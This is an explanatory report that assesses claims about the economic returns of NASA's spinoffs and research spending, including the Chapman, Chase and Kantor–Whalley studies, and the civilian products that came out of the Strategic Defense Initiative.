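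A product that a company reports to the magazine as a success may later fail, and then succeed in a different use. According to The American Scholar, an inflatable suit that NASA made to stop astronauts from blacking out became standard equipment in American ambulances, where crews used it to slow bleeding. In the 1990s, studies found that the suit could restrict breathing and damage tissue, and by 2000 experts no longer recommended it for emergency crews. Doctors later tried a non-inflatable version on women who were bleeding heavily after childbirth. A study in Egypt and Nigeria between 2004 and 2006 found that this version cut blood loss by more than half, and health workers now use it in at least 36 countries.

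Some of the projects cited as NASA success stories were still being tested. At a House hearing in April 1989, witnesses described projects that had supposedly brought social and economic gains. One was the Stirling engine, which burns its fuel outside the cylinders. According to NASA, it was still in a demonstration program meant to find out how well it worked.

### The Chapman survey

In 1989 the Chapman Research Group, a Colorado firm under contract to NASA, made the most thorough attempt to add up the sales and savings from spinoffs. It traced 441 cases that *Spinoff* had reported between 1978 and 1986. The firm found an acknowledged contribution to sales or savings in 342 cases and could quantify it in 259. Those figures, which came from company officials or were calculated from their estimates, totaled $21.3 billion in sales and $316 million in savings.

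| Type of use | Cases with a figure | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 18 | $9.89 billion |
| Industrial processes and manufacturing | 107 | $5.77 billion |
| Medical | 31 | $2.00 billion |
| Consumer products | 18 | $1.28 billion |
| Public safety | 16 | $0.35 billion |
| Energy | 13 | $0.20 billion |
| Communications and data processing | 32 | $0.17 billion |
| Environmental | 11 | $0.02 billion |
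| Other | 13 | $1.65 billion |

Even among the cases that NASA had chosen to publish, 99 out of 441 led to no acknowledged sales or savings. Eighteen transportation cases supplied nearly half of the total sales and savings, and most of that came from commercial aircraft. Helping to build better aircraft is part of NASA's mission. Those sales may be a good argument for its aeronautics research, but they aren't spinoffs from going to space.

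Chapman was more careful about the report's total than the people who quote it. *NASA Technological Spinoff Fables* (1995), by the space analyst John Pike, cites the report's admission that only about $5 billion came from cases in which the product, process or company would not have existed without NASA's technology, including about $1.6 billion from medical instruments. In the other cases, NASA's part could be "a relatively small percentage" of the sales. A summary NASA published in 2011 puts the first group at 67 cases and $5.1 billion.

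The 2011 summary describes the 67 cases as 18% of the total, but they are 15% of the cases traced, 20% of those with an acknowledged benefit and 26% of those with a figure. It also gives two different totals for jobs. NASA's account from 1989 gives 352,000 jobs "created, or retained", or roughly one for every $60,000 of sales. Chapman's researchers projected this number from the sales, so it should not be counted as a separate benefit.

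The claim that NASA spinoffs generated $21.3 billion is exaggerated. The $5.1 billion figure is better, but it still measures sales rather than benefits, and it depends on judgments about what would have existed without NASA, which company officials could not check. Pike compares the $5 billion with NASA's budget of about $55 billion over the same years and concludes that the agency returned ten cents on the dollar. His calculation is also flawed, because sales are not a return, some of the technology came from earlier budgets, and Chapman counted only cases from one magazine. NASA Watch's *NASA Cannot Answer a Simple Basic Question on Its Value* (2016) quotes a disclaimer, which applies equally to boosters and critics, that studies of this kind use small, carefully selected samples and that nobody can extrapolate from them to NASA's benefits as a whole.

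According to the 1989 report, NASA was then distributing about $61,000 in patent royalties from 1988, a figure that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate. The sum is very small compared with $21.3 billion, but it doesn't show that NASA's technology was worthless, because much of it reached companies without a patent license.

### Patents, licenses and the Shuttle

In *NASA: Measuring the R&D Payoff*, Sylvia Kraemer (1999) tried to avoid the magazine's bias. Kraemer, then NASA's director of policy development, was dissatisfied with anecdotes and listed all 2,620 patents that the agency received between 1976 and 1996. She argued that the list was mainly useful for choosing cases at random, though she had not yet done those case studies.

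Companies had licensed 193 of the patents, or about 7%. Kraemer gives 13%, but her figure counts all 338 licenses, and some patents had several. The true share may be higher than 7%, because NASA's record book listed 633 licenses and she could find only 343 in the files, according to a note to one of her tables. Either way, most of NASA's patented inventions were not licensed. She declined to call the rate good or bad without figures from comparable organizations. The licenses cluster in electric motors, synthetic materials, chemical processes and instruments. Kraemer concluded that the payoff was in equipment for industry and research rather than in the consumer products that NASA's spinoffs are famous for.

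NASA also gave up its rights to 1,716 inventions so that its contractors could own them. Kraemer values these waivers at $68.6 billion by assuming that each was worth the $40 million NASA spent on research per patent. This estimate is exaggerated at best, because it treats a cost as a benefit. By the same reasoning, NASA could have doubled the value of its inventions by spending twice as much on each.

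Patent counts also miss some real spinoffs. Kraemer's list leaves out software, so it omits NASTRAN, and it can't include informal help. In the 2000s a conservationist named Jason Holmberg was struggling to match photographs of whale sharks by their spots. A friend at NASA mentioned the problem to colleagues in a bar, and an astronomer suggested an algorithm for matching patterns of stars in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. The American Scholar reports that it worked, and that anyone can now use the system to identify a shark.

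Kraemer's data also provide some of the little evidence on the Shuttle as a source of spinoffs. NASA's share of federal patents peaked in 1983–85 and again in 1989–93, and allowing for the lag between invention and patent, she thought that work on the Shuttle and the space station had probably caused both peaks. She inferred this from the timing, and it concerns patents rather than products. Products with a Shuttle connection include the rugged barcode, Ed Saltzman's disputed truck noses, and a Shuttle-era coating that keeps beer in a cooler cold for two to four hours longer. Pike quotes a 1990 German patent study by Ulrich Schmoch and colleagues that traced many of the standard examples of spinoff to the research boom of the 1960s. Whether the Shuttle was a rich source of spinoffs is undecided, but its advocates can cite much less evidence than Apollo's.

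*Mission-Oriented R & D and the Advancement of Technology* (Robbins, Kelley and Elliott, 1972) was the best-designed of the early studies. It asked leading figures in twelve fields to name the major developments of the previous decade, then traced each one back to see what NASA had contributed. Starting with these developments rather than with NASA's inventions avoided counting only the successes of a single agency. However, NASA paid for the study, its staff helped to identify the contributions, and the researchers chose fields in which it was active.

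Robbins and colleagues found that NASA's contributions were most often incremental, and that major leaps were relatively rare. Most made an advance happen earlier than it otherwise would have. Almost a quarter found commercial uses, and more than half found military or aerospace ones. In integrated circuits, for example, NASA paid for work on depositing clean oxide coatings, which helped manufacturers make a stable type of transistor that soon went into computers and pocket calculators. But many organizations contributed to such advances, and the researchers thought it difficult, if not impossible, to assign each its exact share. The claim that NASA sped up many technologies a little is better supported than most claims about single products.

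The contributions that probably only NASA would have made were most common in fields close to its mission, such as telemetry (sending measurements by radio) and the handling of extremely cold liquids. Schmoch and colleagues found very little spinoff from highly specialized space projects. If both findings are right, NASA was hardest to replace where its needs were most unusual, and the rest of the economy often had the least use for those results. In fields where the civilian value was greatest, such as integrated circuits, other buyers and inventors were close behind NASA.

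## How much did the US economy gain from NASA's spending?

The best-known answer is that the economy got back seven dollars for every dollar NASA spent. The figure goes back to a 1971 study by the Midwest Research Institute, which estimated the return on all American research, private and public, and assumed that NASA's research had done as well as the rest.

Economists make estimates like this to capture benefits that a list of products would miss. They start with the growth of the whole economy and try to work out how much of it NASA caused. *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment*, a 1985 paper by Henry Hertzfeld, is a useful guide to the early attempts. Hertzfeld had been NASA's chief economist and thought its research had certainly helped the economy, which makes his criticisms of the estimates more persuasive.

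### Seven dollars for one

Midwest took the growth in American productivity, subtracted what it could attribute to capital and labor, and adjusted for demographic changes, education, health, the length of the working week and economies of scale. It credited the rest to research and related these gains to past research spending. It concluded that the $29 billion NASA spent between 1959 and 1969 would bring in $207 billion by 1987, an annual return of 33%.

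The leftover growth is a poor measure of research's effect, because it also includes the effects of anything else Midwest overlooked or measured badly. *Research Funding as an Investment* (1986), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, calls attributing this growth to research "inherently dangerous".

Midwest gave NASA credit in proportion to its spending, so even a perfect measure of the return on research would not have shown much about NASA itself. The same method would have credited a soap manufacturer that spent as much on research in the same years with the same return of seven dollars for every dollar spent.

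Midwest also assumed that research stops yielding benefits after 18 years. Hertzfeld objected that knowledge doesn't expire, since later advances build on it. If he is right, this assumption made the estimate too low, so not all of the study's faults exaggerated NASA's benefits. Whether NASA returned seven dollars for every dollar spent remains unsettled, and Midwest's study provides little evidence that it did.

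### How Chase Econometrics arrived at $23 billion

In *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending* (1976), Michael Evans of Chase Econometrics, a forecasting firm under contract to NASA, tried to separate the effect of NASA's research from that of all other research.

He first needed a yearly measure of technological progress. Since nobody can observe this directly, he defined it as the growth in output that growth in labor and capital doesn't explain, and called it gamma (γ):

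γ = output growth − (2/3 × labor growth) − (1/3 × capital growth)

The fractions are roughly the shares of income that go to labor and to capital. Evans measured output as *potential* output, which is what the country could have produced at full employment. Using actual output would have made every recession look like a loss of technical knowledge.

Potential output is itself an estimate, and the choice of estimate can change the answer. For 1970, one series based on the work of the President's Council of Economic Advisers put growth in potential output at 4.0%, while the economist Edward Denison put it at 2.2%. If labor grew by 1.5% that year and capital by 3%, together they would account for 2 percentage points of growth, leaving γ at 2% on the first series and only 0.2% on the second.

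Evans had planned to use Denison's series, but he ran into difficulties when he began testing it and built his main series on the Council's methods instead. His reason was that Denison seemed to underestimate growth in the early 1960s. Still, changing the data after testing has begun makes it easier to find a relationship that isn't there.

Evans then used regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with several others, on the years 1960 to 1974. His final equation was:

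γ = −1.81 + 0.426N + 0.074R + 0.031M − 0.157C

N is NASA's past research spending as a share of gross national product (GNP), and R is the same share for all other research. M reflects the mix of high- and low-technology industries, and C reflects how close the economy was to full capacity. Evans spread the effect of each year's research spending over six later years, with the largest effects in the middle years.

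The most important number is 0.426, the estimated effect of NASA's research. Evans used it to calculate what an extra $1 billion for NASA would do. The table gives his results in billions of 1958 dollars. The last column comes from his final step, a simulation of the whole economy.

| Year | Gain in GNP from $1 billion spent once, in 1975 | Gain from $1 billion spent every year from 1975 | Gain from the same yearly spending in the full simulation |
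|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 1979 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 3.2 |
| 1980 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 6.2 |
| 1981 | 1.90 | 3.12 | 10.3 |
| 1982 | 2.88 | 6.00 | 13.8 |
| 1983 | 3.74 | 9.74 | 17.8 |
| 1984 | 4.26 | 14.00 | 23.3 |

The gain from a single year's spending levels off at $4.26 billion and continues forever, because Evans assumed the economy keeps the knowledge. His 43% return is the discount rate at which all these gains together would be worth exactly the $1 billion NASA spent. If the gains stopped after 1984, the return would still be 38%.

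The first two columns of gains show only what the economy became able to produce. For the last column, Evans put the higher productivity into Chase's model of the American economy. In the model, companies need less labor per unit of output, so their costs and prices fall. Consumers can then buy more, and companies hire more people to meet the demand. By 1984, output in the model was $23 billion higher, consumer prices were 2% lower and there were 800,000 more jobs.

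The $23 billion is the gain in a single year, 1984, after ten years in which NASA had spent an extra $1 billion each year, so it does not mean a return of 23 to 1. Over the whole decade, the simulated gains total about $83 billion for $10 billion of spending, or a little over eight to one. The extra $1 billion a year was also a very large increase for NASA. At the price levels in Evans's report, $1 billion in 1958 dollars was worth about $1.9 billion in 1975, when the agency's entire budget was $3.2 billion.

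Hertzfeld quotes another ratio from the study, 14 to 1, which matches the sum of the undiscounted yearly gains from a single $1 billion through 1984. The ratio depends on where Evans stopped counting, since one more year would have raised it to 18 to 1.

### Why the Chase estimate didn't survive

The GAO reviewed Chase's work at the request of Senator William Proxmire. *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977) attributes $21 billion of the $23 billion to better technology and productivity, and the rest to the demand effect of the spending. Nearly all of the claimed benefit therefore depended on the regression. The GAO considered the study useful exploratory research, but concluded that Chase had not convincingly proved that the benefits were so large.

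According to Hertzfeld, the GAO found the equation very unstable, meaning that reasonable changes to it could change the answer. Chase had tried about sixty versions. Evans presented these as a test that his result had passed, saying that the effect of NASA's research was similar in the alternatives and that even the least favorable version did not alter his general conclusions. Hertzfeld says Chase chose the version that looked best without properly documenting its reasons.

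Sixty versions could not have made up for the shortage of data, because Evans was estimating the effects of four influences from 15 yearly observations. NASA's budget also made only one big movement in that time, rising to a peak in 1966 and then falling. Anything else that affected productivity and rose and fell at about the right time could have produced the same relationship.

The equation also implies that a dollar of NASA's research raised the country's productivity almost six times as much as a dollar of other research (0.426 compared with 0.074). That would be surprising, because companies did much of the other research to improve their own products and processes, while NASA was trying to reach the Moon.

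The permanent gain of $4.26 for each dollar is even harder to believe. NASA's $29 billion of spending between 1959 and 1969 comes to roughly $25 billion in 1958 prices. At Chase's rate, that spending would have been adding more than $100 billion a year to GNP by 1978, about an eighth of the total GNP Evans expected that year.

In 1980 NASA asked Chase to repeat the study with more years of data. The analysts found that some of the original variables did not measure what they were supposed to. After they made corrections, the estimated effect of NASA's research on productivity was no longer statistically different from zero. There may still have been an effect that the method couldn't detect.

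NASA also asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics to look for effects in individual industries. The bureau found a positive relationship between NASA's research and productivity in three industries, no clear relationship in 16, and a negative one in 33. NASA's research is very unlikely to have made 33 industries less productive. The bureau suspected that its results reflected coincidences, such as a study period that began in a boom and ended in a slump. Chase had used nearly the same years, so its positive result could have been a coincidence too.

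Hertzfeld compared the approach to searching a haystack for a needle with a pitchfork. NASA's research was about 0.25% of GNP, less than the margin of error in measuring GNP. The claim that NASA's research earned a 43% return has been neither confirmed nor refuted, and the 1980 study leaves little reason to cite the figure.

The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion in 1986 about federal research in general. Economists had estimated that private research returned more than 20% a year to the companies that paid for it and more than 40% to society, but they could not show comparable returns for federal research, except in some applied programs in agriculture, aeronautics and energy. The office relied heavily on Hertzfeld's review for its discussion of NASA, so the two judgments aren't independent.

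The agency went further and called the idea of measuring the economic return on federal research "inherently flawed", because most of this research has other purposes. That seems too strong for spinoffs, since one can estimate how much money a better insulating material saved even if the purpose of a Moon landing can't be priced. Its other main objection, which is more useful to a funder, is that studies like Chase's measure the average return on all of NASA's past spending, while Congress has to decide about the *next* dollar, which may return much less.

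Such ratios have remained popular anyway. *NASA Economic Math*, a NASA Watch blog post, complains that NASA refused to answer a press inquiry about its claim of "$4.00 returned to the economy".

### Adding up a few technologies

Mathematica, which measured how much NASA sped up a technology, avoided most of these problems by studying four cases in detail: cryogenic insulation, integrated circuits, gas turbine engines and the structural software NASTRAN. Its total of $7 billion for the four is unrelated to Midwest's figure of seven dollars for one.

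Mathematica did not calculate what the four technologies had cost NASA. Hertzfeld calls this a handy way to avoid a difficult choice, since the cost could mean the money spent on one invention, on a group of related projects or on the whole agency. He says the benefits would arrive over ten years, and the Office of Technology Assessment points out that NASA's budget for ten years would be about $30 billion. On that comparison, the benefits from the four technologies would equal nearly a quarter of the agency's spending.

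A quarter would be impressive for four technologies, but the estimate is rough. It depends on how much buyers would have been willing to pay for each improvement, which is hard to know for a product as new as the integrated circuit was. Mathematica also warned against extending the result to the rest of NASA's work. Its $7 billion is still better evidence than Chase's $23 billion, because a reader can check Mathematica's assumptions one technology at a time.

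In 1977 another firm, Mathtech, compared the benefits and costs of nine of the more successful inventions that NASA's technology transfer program had helped companies adopt. The benefits were four times the costs for a cardiac pacemaker, 41 times for a laser tool for cataract surgery and 340 times for a zinc-rich coating. Mathtech counted only the cost of adapting and transferring each invention, reasoning that NASA would have paid for the original research anyway.

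This is the right way to decide whether a space agency should have a technology transfer program. If NASA has already developed the coating, spending a little to find users for it may be an excellent investment. But Mathtech's ratios can't show whether to fund the space agency itself, because they leave out almost all of its costs. The ratios were also partly forecasts, since some of the inventions were still in development, and by 1985 nobody had checked those forecasts.

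The European Space Agency instead had economists at the Louis Pasteur University in Strasbourg interview its contractors. In a 1978 study, the economists estimated that the contractors had gained 2.7 times the value of their contracts. About a third of the benefit came from a more skilled workforce, more than came from technology itself. Two thirds of the benefit appeared in the contractors' business outside space.

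The European result suggests that a list of spinoff products leaves out one of the main things contractors get from a space program. But it doesn't show how much NASA's contractors gained, and companies that depend on a space agency have a reason to speak well of it. Most of the European gains also went to companies the agency was already paying, so they aren't spillovers.

### What NASA's impact reports measure

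NASA now publishes economic impact reports that attribute much larger sums to its work. The first agency-wide report covered fiscal 2019. According to IndraStra's *NASA Released First-ever Agency-wide Economic Impact Study* (2020), researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago estimated that NASA had generated more than $64.3 billion in output, over 312,000 jobs and about $7 billion in taxes. NASA's report for fiscal 2023 gives $75.6 billion in output and 304,803 jobs.

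These figures come from an input-output model, which is essentially a large table of what each industry buys from every other industry. Suppose NASA pays a company $100 million for a spacecraft. The table shows how much the company will probably spend on metal, electronics and wages, what its suppliers will buy in turn, and what all the workers will spend in shops. The model then adds up the sales and jobs at every stage.

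The total is a demand effect. The model calculates it from what NASA bought, so the model would have produced the same $75.6 billion and 304,803 jobs even if every NASA experiment in 2023 had failed. The figure may be a reasonable estimate of the activity connected with NASA's spending, but it is not a return on NASA's research.

Output overstates even economic activity, because in such a model it normally means total sales, which count some goods more than once. If the spacecraft company buys $40 million of electronics and puts them into a $100 million spacecraft, output rises by $140 million, although the finished spacecraft is worth only $100 million. Between the two reports, output rose by about 18%, but consumer prices rose by roughly the same percentage, and the number of jobs fell.

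The model also leaves out the sales and jobs that the same money would have created elsewhere. Evans allowed for these in a less famous part of his study, where he estimated what would happen in 1975 if the government moved $1 billion, in 1971 prices, from other civilian programs to NASA. Manufacturing would gain 20,000 jobs, but the country's total output, adjusted for inflation, would be $820.7 billion either way. Hertzfeld also found that the short-term effects of space spending were much like those of any other government spending, or of a tax cut.

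NASA Watch's *NASA's Economic Impact Study Misses Much of NASA's Economic Impact* objects instead that NASA relied on models and never gave an actual example of a program, the companies it paid and the people they hired. Such examples would make NASA's report easier to check, but they would still describe spending and wouldn't show what the research was worth.

### Did NASA's contracts make anyone more productive?

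The best modern evidence comes from Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley's *Moonshot* (*American Economic Review*, 2025), which studies what happened to American manufacturers when the space program's money arrived.

Kantor and Whalley couldn't simply compare places that received NASA contracts with places that didn't. NASA was in a hurry, so it hired companies that were already good at the work, and those companies might have grown quickly without the contracts. They needed a way to identify companies suited to space work without relying on NASA's choices.

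Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on the technologies in the Soviet space program to identify what a country needed to get into space. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies to find which industries in which counties were already doing relevant work before NASA existed.

Suppose that electronics companies in one county had patented guidance equipment before 1958, and those in another had not. If the two groups had been growing at the same rate, and the first began to grow faster once NASA was spending heavily, then NASA is the likely cause. Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2023), an earlier draft, makes this kind of comparison for large urban counties between 1947 and 1992, using the government's census of manufacturers and records of NASA's payments to contractors. Industries like the first group had not been growing noticeably faster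 before the space race. The results also held when Kantor and Whalley allowed for military contracts, which often went to similar companies.

NASA's money made the favored industries much larger, with more workers, equipment and output. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor put their growth at 35% to 50% relative to industries and counties without the same background. But the favored industries did not become noticeably more productive, and neither other industries in the same county nor companies in neighboring counties seemed to benefit.

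This is a serious problem for the idea that the space program enriched the country through its technology. If NASA's contractors had learned better ways of making things, they should have gotten more out of each worker and machine, and some nearby companies should have copied them or hired their engineers. New technologies can take decades to spread, as computers did, so Kantor and Whalley followed the companies until 1992, but the effects in the late 1980s and early 1990s were not much bigger than in the 1960s and 1970s.

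Kantor's explanation is that the Moon program combined existing ideas and sped up their development, without necessarily adding to fundamental knowledge. This fits the older finding by Robbins and colleagues that NASA's contributions were mostly incremental. Kantor's explanation is an interpretation, though, and factory data can't show where an idea came from. Speeding up a technology can also be very valuable, as the integrated circuit may show.

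### Why the multiplier fell from 1.6 to 0.3

Kantor and Whalley also estimated a fiscal multiplier. In the American Economic Association interview, Whalley said it was about 0.3, meaning that each dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents to output. Florida State University, where Kantor teaches, compares this with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. On these figures, the Moon program was a rather poor way to stimulate the economy.

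But in the 2023 draft, Kantor and Whalley gave a multiplier of 1.6, more than five times as high. In that draft they described the economic effects on the space industries as "meaningful" and about as large as those of ordinary government spending. In the published abstract they call the effects "only modest", and they have since changed the working paper's abstract to match.

Neither the published abstract nor the interview explains the change, but the estimates used for comparison fell too. The draft compared 1.6 with estimates of 1.8 and 2.0 for other government spending, while the university compares 0.3 with 0.6 to 0.8. The two versions may therefore define the multiplier differently, so a lower estimate of what NASA achieved may not explain the whole drop. That is a guess, and until someone confirms the reason, the 0.3 deserves less confidence than the rest of the study.

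Multipliers are uncertain. *The Government Spending Multiplier* (Salmon 2025) reviews published estimates that range from −3 to 3, depending on the data, the model and the state of the economy. Kantor and Whalley's draft measured the multiplier by manufacturing output alone. If the published figure does the same, it leaves out what the contractors' workers spent in local shops and restaurants, and comparing it with a multiplier for the whole economy would understate the effect of NASA's spending.

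The case against large spillovers holds whichever multiplier is right. In both the draft and the published version, Kantor and Whalley found that NASA's spending raised output no more than other government spending does, and they could not detect any local gain in productivity.

### What Kantor and Whalley could not observe

Kantor and Whalley warn in their 2023 draft that their estimates are probably lower bounds on the technological benefits of the space program. They looked only at manufacturing, so they would have missed a benefit to hospitals, farms or software companies, and they could not observe benefits in other countries. They also studied NASA's payments to contractors and left out the work of its own research centers and of universities.

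Contractors accounted for 90% of the people working for NASA in 1965, and universities for only 1.7%, so the omitted research was a small part of the program, though it may have been unusually fruitful. The iron treatment for polluted ground, for example, came from Kennedy Space Center. Even if it had been worth billions, it would hardly have shown up in Kantor and Whalley's data on manufacturers.

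A comparison between places can also miss a benefit that reaches all of them. NASTRAN was useful to engineers whether or not their county had patented space technology before 1958. If it made manufacturers everywhere 1% more productive, the favored counties and the others would have gained equally, and comparing them would not have revealed the gain. Kantor and Whalley estimated how NASA's activity in one place affected others through trade and migration, and found little overall effect. But that estimate would not capture the benefit of software that engineers in any county could obtain directly.

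Whalley advises judging a program like Apollo by how much people value sending someone to the Moon and bringing them back, not by its general spillovers. An advocate who still wants to rely on spillovers would need to find them outside manufacturing, outside the contractors' counties or outside the United States, and nobody has yet produced a reliable total for any of these.

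## Did the Strategic Defense Initiative yield the civilian technology it promised?

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) led to some useful civilian technology, including a material for artificial hips and software that still runs particle accelerators. But its supporters had forecast trillions of dollars in sales, and the known products fall far short of that.

### The shield

President Reagan wanted a defense that could destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1987) describes a plan to attack a long-range missile in stages during its 25- to 30-minute flight. The defense would have three to five minutes to hit the rocket while its engines burned. It would have further chances as the missile released its warheads and decoys, as these coasted through space, and as the warheads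 fell through the atmosphere, which takes less than a minute.

If three layers of defense each miss 10% of the warheads, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, get through. Of 10,000 warheads, ten would arrive. If each layer missed 30%, 270 would arrive. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently, but if one layer misclassifies a warhead as a decoy, the next might well do the same.

SDI never built its planned missile shield. After almost four years, the program had not yet destroyed a missile with a laser or a particle beam, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prospects of 'Star Wars' Spinoffs Stir Hope, Doubt*. An experimental interceptor hit a mock warhead over the Pacific in 1991, but that year President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping a small or accidental attack. When SDI was renamed in 1993, no part of the shield was in service.

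Experts disagreed on whether an effective missile defense was feasible, and *SDI spinoffs* suggested that Congress might therefore have to consider the spinoffs when deciding on funding.

### Five to twenty trillion dollars

James Ionson, who ran SDI's Office of Innovative Science and Technology, forecast an "industrial revolution". One of his examples was a class of light, heat-resistant materials that might be used in car engines. Other enthusiasts suggested using SDI's lasers to take the salt out of seawater and its mirrors to light highways. While campaigning in Colorado in 1986, Reagan compared SDI to the space program and promised new industries and jobs.

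The most ambitious forecast was that private companies would sell $5 trillion to $20 trillion worth of SDI spinoffs. *SDI's Trillion Dollar Dividend* (1988), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, attributes this estimate to the market research firm Business Communications Company and cites the *New York Times Magazine* of August 24, 1986. The paper doesn't explain how the firm arrived at the number or how many years of sales it covers. For comparison, the total output of the American economy in 1986 was about $4.6 trillion.

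Heritage cited Apollo's achievements as evidence that the forecast was realistic. It put Apollo's cost at over $5 billion a year for a decade, about twice the total that The Planetary Society found in NASA's budget documents. It also credited Apollo with 60,000 spinoffs, worth $600 million to $700 million a year by NASA's estimate. Even if that estimate is right, Apollo's spinoffs would take more than 7,000 years to reach the forecast $5 trillion, which makes Apollo strong evidence against the forecast.

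The paper also urged the Reagan administration to use the "spinoff argument" more vigorously, especially against people who said SDI would cost too much. The Pentagon later denied that it had ever justified SDI by promising substantial commercial applications. That denial is hard to reconcile with the program's 1987 report to Congress, which called a substantial return on investment "obvious" and listed 13 promising areas, from food preservation to heart disease, without estimating sales for any of them.

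### Why skeptics expected little

In 1988 the Council on Economic Priorities, a New York research group, published a yearlong study of SDI's economic effects. The Council concluded that any commercial spinoffs were "unlikely to be substantial in relation to the cost of the program", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian Advances From 'Star Wars' Unlikely, Study Finds*. It thought SDI's military goals were too fixed for the program to produce much else. A year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' May Harm Economy, Research Group Says*, the Council had given the related reasons that much of the work was secret and that SDI was developing specific hardware rather than fostering basic research.

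The Pentagon called the 1988 study "fundamentally flawed". The Council had criticized SDI in almost all of its earlier work, so its conclusion was predictable, but its reasons can be judged separately from its politics. Secrecy delayed at least one important civilian use of SDI's research, in astronomy. The study's point about hardware is weaker, because the program also paid for a good deal of open research at universities.

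The economist Lester Thurow argued that equipment for space has to be extremely light, small and reliable, and that these qualities are worth much less on Earth. He was wrong about small size, which is valuable in phones, for example. He had a stronger case when he said that civilian companies had made most of the major inventions of recent decades and the military had adopted them later.

John Pike, then at the Federation of American Scientists, asked how much of SDI's research other agencies were already doing. The Army and DARPA, for example, were already working on the rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force and which Heritage hoped would destroy Soviet tanks. According to SDI's own report, the organization was put together in 1984 from research projects already under way. This supports Pike's objection, since some of what those projects produced would have existed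 without SDI.

Critics also feared that SDI would draw scientists away from civilian research. On military research in general, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Defense Conversion* (1993) credits defense money with helping to launch the semiconductor and computer industries, but calls military spending "an unfocused and expensive way" to advance commercial technology.

### How SDI counted its successes

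SDI set up an Office of Technology Applications in 1986 to find civilian users for its research. Nick Montanarelli, the office's deputy director, describes its methods in *Commercializing Strategic Defense Initiative Technology* (1993). The office ran a free database with nearly 2,000 summaries of SDI technologies, published a newsletter, and held about eight meetings a year at which business experts advised researchers on how to sell their inventions. When he wrote, over 200 researchers had received this advice, and 19 had started companies.

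The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization's *Technology Transition Program*, a report by SDI's successor with figures to October 1993, counts about 5,900 requests for information about newsletter articles in 1992. It also lists 58 press articles over 16 months, six of them written by the program's own staff, and more than 400 names added to a mailing list after one conference. These figures show that people were hearing about SDI's technology, but not whether it led to useful products.

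The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization's *1994 Technology Applications Report* (1995) is more informative. It claims roughly 170 products on the market, at least 200 patents, about 230 business alliances and at least 28 new companies or subsidiaries. But it gives no total for sales, and it counts every product equally, regardless of how many units were sold.

Diamond coatings were one of the technologies SDI promoted most. They had contributed to three commercial products and at least 31 patents, mostly in small markets such as windows for X-ray equipment. The report acknowledges that they had not produced the "big payoff", which would be diamond computer chips that outperformed other chips for the money.

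The office also pointed to the growth of the small companies it had funded. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Technology Applications Report* (1992) says that companies that won small-business contracts from SDI in at least two different years grew by an average of 48%, and that government money alone couldn't explain this. But SDI had chosen these companies because they looked promising, and then chosen them again, so many might have grown quickly anyway. A fair test would compare them with similar companies that narrowly missed a contract.

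SDI's small-business program had spent $200 million by late 1993, and its program for innovative science had spent $663 million. Together they account for at most about 3% of SDI's $30 billion cost, but they paid for many of the products in the reports. Both programs considered commercial potential when choosing projects, so their products are better evidence for funding promising inventions than for building a missile shield. A 1982 law required federal agencies to set up small-business research programs, so some of these companies could probably have won similar contracts from other agencies.

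### What became of the products

Most of the reports date from a time when the products were new or still in development. The table follows seven of them.

| Product | Where the claim appears | What SDI's office said | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam for hip implants | Montanarelli | A foam for insulating rocket nozzles helped bone grow in goats | Led to a porous metal that surgeons still use in artificial joints |
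| EPICS control software | Ballistic Missile Defense Organization | One of the year's commercial success stories | Runs accelerators and telescopes in many countries |
| Double-layer capacitors | Montanarelli | Would give electric cars more range and acceleration | Found uses in buses and other machines, but electric cars rely on better batteries |
| Brighter brake lights | Strategic Defense Initiative Organization | AstroPower's light-emitting diodes would help drivers react sooner | Such lights became common, but AstroPower went bankrupt in 2004 |
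| Magnetic cataract surgery | Montanarelli | A spinning magnetic bead would break up the cataract | Surgeons still mostly use ultrasound |
| Light-activated dye against AIDS | Montanarelli | Trials in patients were about to begin | Never became a standard treatment |
| Diamond parts for flat screens | Ballistic Missile Defense Organization | A large market was "just now emerging" | Liquid crystal screens took the market |

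The hip implant is one of the best cases of a civilian spinoff from SDI. Under SDI small-business contracts, the California company Ultramet made a carbon foam and coated it with other materials to withstand hot rocket exhaust. In January 1992 a medical company, Implex, licensed the foam because bone could grow into its pores. Implex later made implants from foam coated with the metal tantalum, and the orthopedics company Zimmer bought Implex in 2004. The evidence supports the claim that SDI research led to this material. The material's value is less than its sales suggest, though, because surgeons had other porous metals to choose from.

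EPICS is software that scientists use to operate thousands of magnets, pumps and sensors from one control room. It is less well known than consumer products, but it has lasted well. Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote its forerunner to control an accelerator for SDI's particle beam research, then developed it further with Argonne National Laboratory. The claim that EPICS came from SDI holds up, although without it laboratories would have written or bought other software.

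In other cases, the technology was older than the program. Heritage describes Bioglass, a material that bonds with living bone, as "developed under SDI". This is false, because Larry Hench and his colleagues at the University of Florida invented it around 1969. SDI's 1992 report says that a compact accelerator used in a California cancer center was developed for SDI's particle beam weapon. This is exaggerated, because SDI did pay for work on such accelerators, but Soviet physicists had proposed the design around 1970.

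### Sharper telescopes

Adaptive optics is SDI's best-known contribution to science. Starlight bends slightly as it passes through pockets of warm and cool air, and because the air keeps moving, the star twinkles and its image blurs. In green light, a perfect four-meter telescope could distinguish two points about 0.03 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The atmosphere typically blurs the image to about one arcsecond, so without correction a large telescope loses most of the sharpness its mirror should provide.

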